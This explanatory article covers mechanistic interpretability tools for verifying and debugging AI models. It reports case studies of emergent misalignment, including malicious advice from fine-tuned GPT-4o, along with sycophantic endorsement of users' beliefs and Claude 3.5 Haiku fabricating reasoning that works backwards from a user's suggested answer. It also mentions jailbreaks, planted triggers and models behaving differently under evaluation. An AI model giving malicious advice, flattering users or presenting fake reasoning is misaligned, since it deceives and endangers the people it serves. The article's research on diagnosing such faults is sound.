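# Mechanistic interpretability as a tool for verifying and debugging AI systems of different kinds

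## What the tools do, and what verifying and debugging mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal quantities and computations that produce it. It is needed because developers don't specify what computation a network should perform. They write a training procedure and choose the data, and the procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines success practically, as understanding a network's decision-making well enough to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to accomplish some other task.

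Other ways of explaining networks examine their internal mechanisms less directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes three of them. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs, attributional methods estimate how much each part of the input mattered, and concept-based methods search the internal activity for ideas that a person chose beforehand. Mechanistic work aims to identify the causal steps between input and output, ideally as explicitly as pseudocode. The categories overlap in practice, and some tools now called "mechanistic" are older than the term.

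An engineer can use a mechanistic explanation to show that a system meets a requirement, or to find and repair the cause when it does not. Other methods serve both purposes without examining the network's internals, so an explanation can be true and still not be worth the effort of producing it.

### How a transformer passes activations along

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what layer $l$ does to the vector of token $t$ as two additions:

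$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Here $x_{pre}$ is the vector as it enters the layer and $x_{mid}$ is the vector halfway through. The sum runs over attention heads $h$, which carry information from one token to another. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information from the position of "France" to the position of "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second table to get back to the original size. The units between the two tables are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible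 next token.

A network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing one input. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This additive form matters to nearly every tool described here because it lets an experimenter remove, replace or add one contribution without changing the rest of the sum.

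### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to analyse a network is neuron by neuron. This would be convenient if each neuron fired for only one visual property, such as the colour red or a curve facing left, as in the ideal image classifier that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most real neurons are less specific. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that researchers counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in one small language model. How common polysemantic neurons are is disputed, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features that a learned tool picks out in late layers match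 single neurons.

The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that spans several neurons. For example, suppose a layer of two neurons represents three properties with directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first property is present, the neurons hold the values (1, 0). Multiplying these values by the matching coordinates of each direction and adding the results gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes the readings to 1, 0 and 0, correctly showing that only the first property is present.

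If the properties at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) occur together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties register at half their true strength. Packing is therefore useful only when properties seldom occur together. The first neuron's value changes with each of the three properties, so on its own it looks like a polysemantic neuron.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this sort to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the others. As the properties became rarer, it represented more of them, with some interference between them. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large networks have room for a huge number of properties. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and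 polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove it. Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes. A network might use exactly perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons, or noise during training might spread one property over several neurons.

Researchers have accordingly moved from analysing neurons to analysing features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for something a person can name. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define a feature as anything the network represents that can't be split into simpler independent parts, so some features might have no human name. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the whole network as a graph with a set of nodes $V$ and a set of weighted connections $E$, and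 defines a circuit as a smaller graph, with nodes $V_C \subseteq V$ and connections $E_C \subseteq E$, that performs one coherent computation. In an image model, for example, a curve detector and its connections to later units that respond to more complex shapes would form part of a circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features lie packed across neurons, someone has to unpack them. The sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train for that purpose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of readable features from a transformer with a single layer, and the method later spread to far bigger models. In its basic form it does this:

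$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $x$ holds the $d$ activations under study. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, one for each feature in a learned list, and $n$ is usually far larger than $d$. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is a pattern to look for in $x$, and the numbers in $b_{enc}$ shift the threshold at which each feature switches on. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The output $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how active its feature is, plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$. Training makes the following quantity small:

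$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right term adds up the sizes of the feature activations, so minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The researcher picks $\lambda$ to balance accuracy against sparsity. Shrinking every entry of $z$ while lengthening the decoder columns to compensate would lower the penalty without changing anything else, so designers commonly fix the length of the columns. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

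These tools don't label the features they find, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this procedure yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a label is a guess until another experiment supports it.

A transcoder has the same two-step form and a different target. Its input $x$ is what enters an MLP, and its output has to match what leaves that MLP:

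$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

with $z$ again standing for the output of the ReLU. So a sparse autoencoder redescribes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of its computation. The gain shows up in attribution, the estimate of how much one internal component contributed to another or to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues show that feature $i$ in one layer contributes to feature $i'$ in a later layer, along the direct path at the same token, by

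$$z_i(x) \times \left( f_{dec,i} \cdot f_{enc,i'} \right)$$

where $f_{dec,i}$ is the decoder column of the earlier feature and $f_{enc,i'}$ the encoder row of the later one. The bracket contains only weights. It is the same for every input, which a test on any particular prompt could never establish. (Paths that run through attention heads need a further term, and that one does vary with the input.) The same trick works back to the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the weights alone picked out "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" as the fragments that would activate it most, and the authors concluded that it responds to Polish surnames.

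In a blind inspection of 50 features of each kind, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, so the more convenient transcoders were no harder to interpret in this sample. An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder takes one MLP's input and predicts contributions to the outputs of that MLP and every later one. Both types have many features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

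Both tools are replacement networks, which people study in place of part of the original model because they are easier to read. What people learn from a replacement applies to the original only to the extent that the replacement is faithful, meaning that it matches what the original does. A common check is to insert the replacement into the model and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues report that with a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. There are also more formal tests of faithfulness.

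### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher collects labelled examples, runs them through the model, records the activations at some layer, fits the classifier, and scores it on held-out examples. Probes take little compute, but they can detect only properties that someone thought to label. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues would treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about causes, to be confirmed by other methods.

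In patching, one of those other methods, the experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on a second prompt that differs in the fact of interest, and repeats that second run with one saved activation copied in. For example, the two prompts could be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and the copied activation could be the output of one MLP at the position of the country's name. The probabilities in this table are invented.

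| Run | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| France prompt, untouched | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Italy prompt, untouched | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Italy prompt, one activation copied from the France run | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The gap between the untouched runs is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for "Paris". The copied activation closes 0.68 − 0.02 = 0.66 of it, or 75 per cent. If copying the output of a different MLP had raised "Paris" only to 0.03, it would have closed about 1 per cent, and the researcher would test another component. The result shows that this activation carries much of what distinguishes France from Italy. The test cannot measure anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city, because copying cannot change what was already equal.

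Each such test requires another run of the model, so testing hundreds of thousands of features takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to changes, which is often untrue in networks, so careful researchers use it to shortlist components and then run the actual patching test on those.

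Ablation removes an activation instead of importing one. The simplest way is to set it to zero, but the component may never take that value in normal use, so the resulting damage can come more from the unusual value than from losing what the component does. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is less disruptive. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it under those conditions.

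Steering changes a model's activations from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$ while it runs, where $v$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. For example, chat models have a direction that affects whether they refuse harmful requests, and adding or subtracting it changes how often they refuse. Steering can therefore be used to test what a direction does and, crudely, to repair a model's behavior.

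### Three grades of verification

"Verification" covers evidence of very different strength, so a claim that a tool helps verify AI means little until we know how strong the evidence is. A working division has three grades: testing on samples, auditing for hidden problems, and proof over a stated set of inputs. For example, a bank may need to verify that its customer-service model never discloses an account number to anyone but the account's holder.

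Testing means running the model on many conversations and counting disclosures. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. This bound applies to conversations drawn from the same source as the trials. It does not rule out failures set off by a trigger phrase that a malicious supplier of training data planted and no tester will type by accident, or failures by a model that behaves differently under evaluation.

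Auditing is a deliberate search for problems of that kind by people who don't know in advance what they will find. Auditors may use clever prompts, the training data, the model's internals, or all three. Finding a problem is strong evidence, since others can confirm it by reproducing the bad behaviour. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the same auditors find faults planted on purpose. The most ambitious version, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss under the name enumerative safety, would list every component of a network and check that none serves the forbidden purpose. Nobody has a complete list, because current tools leave reconstruction errors.

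Proof, or formal verification, shows mathematically that the system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Engineers already do this for some safety-critical software. For the bank, someone would first have to define "disclose" and "holder" as mathematical conditions on text, which may well be harder than the proof. Requirements on small numerical systems are easier to state. For example, a classifier must give the same label to every image in which each pixel differs from the matching pixel in a given image by less than some amount. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was far from able to support proofs of interesting properties for large general models.

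The grades differ in breadth as well as strength. A proof about a narrow set of inputs can be less useful to the bank than a competent audit, and a flawless proof of the wrong requirement is useless. Interpretability could help at each grade by suggesting inputs to test, giving auditors another place to look, or reducing a network's computation to something simple enough to reason about.

### Five steps of debugging

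Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list debugging as one use of mechanistic interpretability, which involves tracing faulty reasoning to specific circuits and then fixing or retraining the model. Debugging therefore requires more than tracing. Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney.

1. Notice. A user complains, or a monitor raises an alarm.
2. Reproduce. The engineer finds prompts on which the error occurs reliably, and close neighbours on which it does not.
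3. Locate the cause. The fault might lie in how the model stores the fact, in how it retrieves it, or in a habit of naming the most famous city. These call for different repairs.
4. Repair. The options include editing weights, steering, training on corrected examples, or putting a filter on the output.
5. Check that nothing else broke. The engineer repeats the failing prompts and tries paraphrases, then questions about Melbourne and Canada, then tasks that have no connection with geography.

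In debugging, examining a model's internals is most naturally used to locate the cause of a failure. The neighbouring prompts from the reproduction step provide the pairs that patching needs. But an engineer can skip locating the cause, train on a few hundred corrected examples, and go straight to checking. According to Sharkey and colleagues, developers still mostly debug with techniques that do not rely on internal workings. Correctly finding a cause is therefore not enough to show that an interpretability tool improves debugging. The resulting repair must also be better, use fewer resources or do less damage than the one the engineer would have made without the tool.

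### Different paradigms, and two senses of competing

Systems other than language models also need verifying and debugging. Convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks, and the diffusion models that generate pictures pass information along differently from transformers, so a method that depends on tokens or attention heads may not carry over. Agents trained by reward take actions that change what they see next, so a fault may appear only over a long sequence of steps. Symbolic programs consist of explicit rules that a person can read and a proof tool can process, and hybrid systems combine such programs with learned networks. Some networks and other learned models are built to be readable from the start, such as the concept bottleneck model, which must make its decision through a layer of concepts that people defined in advance. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority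 of mechanistic work has looked at only three model families (convolutional image models and two kinds of text transformer), and they regard it as an open question how far the findings generalise.

Across such a range of systems, asking whether interpretability competes with other approaches can mean two easily confused things. One is whether it competes as a source of evidence for the same claim. For example, two teams might check a claim that an existing system has no planted trigger, one with access to the internals and the other able only to send prompts. The right measure is uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it, given equal resources and faults that nobody picked to suit the tool. Sharkey and colleagues note that such comparisons were still relatively uncommon, and that the tools had not proved consistently useful in those that existed.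 A tool can be worth having even if it doesn't outperform the alternatives, since evidence from inside and outside the system can be combined, and catching even a few faults that other methods miss justifies some of the effort of using it.

The question may instead be which way to build a system. One option is to build a readable system rather than explain an opaque network, and the comparison has to include accuracy, development cost and the range of tasks the readable system can handle. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. A bank that can reach its accuracy target for loan decisions with a small decision tree has no opaque network to reverse-engineer, so better sparse autoencoders would not help it. Nor does the decision tree help a company that has already trained a large language model and has to decide which checks on it are worth paying for.

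## Finding the internal cause of a known fault

Patching, ablation and steering take too much compute to run on every feature, so an engineer looking for the cause of a bad output first needs a shortlist. A less intensive calculation produces the shortlist, usually by comparing the faulty behaviour with something better, such as an earlier version of the model or a good answer from the same model.

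### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If a fault appears only afterwards, they can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Emergent misalignment is one such fault. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) includes an example from a version trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, this version listed robbing a bank first, whereas the original GPT-4o had suggested freelance work.

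In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, each with a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong reply caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct replies did not. They measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and having a second language model count the answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

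To look for a cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used pretraining text, the general text from which a model first learns, because they suspected that the relevant features formed at that stage. They then ran the models from before and after fine-tuning on the 44 questions and gave each feature $i$ a score:

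$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,after} - \bar{z}_i^{\,before}$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average activation over the questions. A feature whose average rose from 0.2 before fine-tuning to 1.7 afterwards would score 1.5. The researchers averaged each feature's scores over nine misaligned models and steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 highest-scoring features. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

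None of the nine features with the largest increases made that final list of ten. The most powerful feature ranked tenth by size of change, and the lowest-ranked on the list was 573rd. So the size of the change was good enough to cut two million candidates to a thousand, but a poor guide to which of the thousand mattered most.

Wang and colleagues called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as villains in fiction. In chat data, it was strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

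Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the bad training data, produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed the fault in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal information. The toxic persona direction increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. The toxic persona feature is therefore only one of several features that control different parts of emergent misalignment.

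The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from pretraining text, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whichever characters make bad advice more likely, along with their other habits. This explanation fits the steering results, but the researchers did not trace the circuits through which these features act, and they present the explanation as plausible, not established.

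Watching the toxic persona feature sometimes gave an earlier warning than testing the outputs. When only 5 per cent of the training replies were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the outputs at 25 per cent bad replies for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had found it in models with an obvious fault.

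An engineer could have tried to fix the model with good training data without knowing about the feature, only that the original data was bad. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to 0 per cent misalignment. A similar amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original bad data, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of misaligned behaviours, all rates fell but some did not return fully to their original levels. The feature study helped by explaining why such different kinds of bad data had the same effect, and why so little good data reversed it.

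Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew the behaviour in advance, a language model could grade it, a fixed set of questions reproduced it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Bad behaviour was also probably among the largest changes that such narrow training made inside the model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that under such conditions the comparison may not even need a sparse autoencoder. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer they took the average difference between the two activation vectors at each of the first five token positions:

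$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{j,n}^{\,after} - h_{j,n}^{\,before}\right)$$

They read this vector with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats tokens. The model's next-token prediction then gives a rough idea of what the vector represents. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector and read its output. Training on number sequences had given one of their models a preference for cats, and the top predicted tokens for its vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science".

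Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned from fine-tuning. With the readings and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only send prompts did so for 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts. On details, the agent with the readings earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models, and the prompt-only agent did so for 1 per cent.

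These traces appear to come from overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the model can lower its training error by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces considerably. When the two kinds of sample were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grades fell to 2 or below. Models that had been through broad chat training showed little or no trace. The method could therefore be very useful to an engineer who inherits a narrowly fine-tuned model without its training data, but much less useful if the model has had months of varied training. It identifies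 the theme of the training rather than the cause of any particular answer.

### Comparing two answers from one model

Many faults have no fault-free earlier model to compare against, and even when one exists, the largest differences between the models may not be the ones that cause the fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a single model that sometimes answered a prompt well and sometimes badly, to find which features had pushed it towards the bad answer.

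Let $S$ be a score for the output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the bad answer. Let $a$ be the activation vector at one token, and suppose a feature with direction $d$ and activation $z$ contributes $z\,d$ to it. Removing the feature changes $a$ to $a - z\,d$. The gradient $\nabla_a S$ lists how fast the score rises as each number in $a$ rises. For a small enough change, the new score is therefore

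$$S(a - z\,d) \approx S(a) - z\,(d \cdot \nabla_a S)$$

and the feature's contribution is the score that disappears with it:

$$S(a) - S(a - z\,d) \approx z\,(d \cdot \nabla_a S)$$

A feature's contribution to the score is its activation multiplied by the score's sensitivity to the feature's direction. In an invented example, a model gives a hostile answer, and two features are active on the prompt.

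| Feature | Activation $z$ | Sensitivity $d \cdot \nabla_a S$ | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is a question | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Angry argument | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The question feature is more than three times as active, but the anger feature contributes six times as much. An engineer who sorted features by activation would steer with the wrong one first. Sorting by sensitivity alone can also mislead, because it favours features that could push the model strongly towards the answer but may not have been active on this prompt.

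The formula in the OpenAI post looks slightly different:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $i$ labels the feature and $t$ the token. The vector $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so $g_t = -\nabla_a S$, and writing the formula in terms of the score removes the minus sign. The post compares the activation with its average $\bar{a}$ over many prompts, rather than with zero, so that a feature's constant, moderate activity does not count. The product $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation vector points along the feature's direction. It stands in for $z$, but the two are equal only when the direction has length one and nothing else in the vector points along it. Under those conditions and with a zero baseline, the post's formula reduces to activation times sensitivity.

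This is the gradient shortcut behind attribution patching, with an average taking the place of activations from a second prompt.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the attribution for a good answer from the attribution for a bad answer to the same prompt. They calculate both over the prompt's tokens, where the activations are identical because the model has not yet started to answer. Only the gradients differ:

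$$\delta_{i,t}^{\,bad} - \delta_{i,t}^{\,good} = \left((g_t^{\,good} - g_t^{\,bad}) \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

In the invented case, suppose the good answer has a sensitivity of 0.01 to the question feature and −0.1 to the anger feature. The question feature contributes 0.1 to both answers, so its difference is zero. The anger feature contributes 0.6 to the bad answer and −0.3 to the good one, a difference of 0.9. Contributions from features that help the model write any answer tend to cancel, which leaves the features that favour the bad answer over the good one. Averaging over tokens and many pairs of answers then reduces noise from particular prompts.

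The researchers tried this on two faults. The first model became emergently misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they sampled 148 pairs. In each case, they used steering to test the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. They subtracted each feature from the faulty model to see whether its behaviour improved, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the health model's new answers.

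For comparison, they also took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty model and the well-behaved one, which is close to the ranking in the earlier study. For both faults and both steering directions, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This is fairly good evidence that attribution is a useful way to choose which features to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing find the result unsurprising because attribution, unlike a difference in activation, estimates causal effect. They expect the activation ranking to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which would also change many irrelevant features.

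The same feature ranked first on the attribution list for both faults. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature tested. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on emotionally charged political argument and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text. Two faults that a user would report as separate bugs may therefore share part of their cause. The size of that part is harder to establish, because a feature may have a much larger effect when an experimenter turns it up than it had in the original answer.

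Like attribution patching, this estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the feature's actual value and the baseline. Suppose the score is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1, and one feature supplies all of an $x$ of 6. The slope there is about 0.0025, so the estimated contribution is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Removing the feature lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.5, so its actual contribution is about 0.498. The estimate is more than thirty times too small, and the feature might be left off the shortlist. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual value, but it needs more computation.

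Other scores that are quick to compute can also differ from the results of intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effects implied by a probe with the effects of ablating single features in four language models. Where the two agreed on the direction of the effect, the probe overstated its size by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11, depending on the model. The probe also missed features with a real effect, almost always because they were never active at the final token, the only token it used. This analysis was post hoc and covered a different kind of score, but it is another reason to treat any ranking as a list of candidates to test.

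### Tracing the steps behind one answer

A ranked list of features doesn't show how they work together. To recover the intermediate steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic.

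To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features for Haiku. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. They also add any difference between the transcoder's output and an MLP's output as an "error node", so that the final output matches the original exactly. As with an ordinary transcoder, the strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which here covers all the direct paths between the two features, including those through the fixed attention patterns. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph included a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". If a Dallas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to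 a Texas feature, it would supply 2 units of the Texas feature's input. To check the path, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

They used the same approach to diagnose an error. When a user asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. A famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for him, but that doesn't explain why the model guessed at all. When a user asked the same thing about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

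Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in conversations with a user. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while "known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. On the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

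The researchers tested this in the real model. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Karpathy prompt made the can't-answer features more active, and with enough inhibition the model refused to answer. Activating the known-answer features on the Batson prompt had the opposite effect and made the model invent an answer. Not every test worked. For example, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

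The most relevant general measure of what the graph left out is the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error on Haiku, which was 21.7 per cent. On average, then, roughly a fifth of what the MLPs did ended up in error nodes that nobody can interpret. This figure is an average over many texts and layers, so the gap on the Karpathy prompt could have been larger or smaller.

Errors also compound along a path. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which credits each step whose inputs are readable, and a stricter replacement score, which credits only paths that are readable all the way back to the prompt. If every step had 80 per cent readable inputs, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the strength of a two-step path would be readable from end to end. On one example prompt for a smaller model with 18 layers, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The researchers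 then prune weak nodes so that people can read the graph. Their default setting typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces completeness by a further 20 per cent.

The Karpathy case exposed another gap, which none of these scores covers. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but the key fact in this error was that the can't-answer features were inactive, so an engineer would not have seen them in the Karpathy graph alone. The researchers identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and looking for features active for only one of the names.

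The graphs also could not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. A later update on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention. In the original study, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. An engineer who has to explain a particular error cannot select cases this way and should expect the method to fail more often than it works.

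### What edited prompts could have shown

Someone with no access to the model's internals could have reached much of the Karpathy diagnosis. Two prompts were enough to show the contrast between Karpathy and Batson. A tester could extend the comparison to a few hundred researchers, asking the model in separate conversations for each one's field and the title of one of their papers. If the model invented titles mainly for people whose field it knew but whose papers it didn't, that would be strong evidence that name recognition triggers the false answers. The tester could then change a single letter in a famous name and see whether the refusals returned.

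This would give an engineer most of what a repair needs: a description of when the error occurs and many failing examples to train on. It would not show how recognising a name leads the model to answer. A familiar name might suppress a refusal that is otherwise the default, or it might directly strengthen the tendency to answer. Both would produce the same pattern of refusals, so the evidence for suppression comes from the inhibition test. The distinction matters for repairing the model by steering, but probably much less for retraining it.

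In another case Lindsey and colleagues ran an edited-prompt test themselves. They asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it the answer a user had suggested. The graph indicated that the model was working backwards from the suggested answer while presenting its reasoning as a real calculation. When they changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a problem the model could solve, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone who suspected that the model was copying the suggested answer could have run this test without the graph.

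Forming a suspicion about the cause is often harder than testing it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that internal tools are most valuable for producing hypotheses that people would not think of. They believe their graphs did this, although they ran no blinded comparison with investigators who had only prompts. They also say that when the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours. However, someone must first train a transcoder for the model, whereas editing a prompt takes almost no effort.

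Prompt tests could also have partly explained emergent misalignment. The 44 questions showed that the fault was broad, and training on correct advice as a control showed that the bad content caused it. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for giving bad answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character, which hinted at the persona explanation. A tester could have followed this up by asking the original model to play various characters and checking which of them gave the same mix of bad answers as the fine-tuned models.

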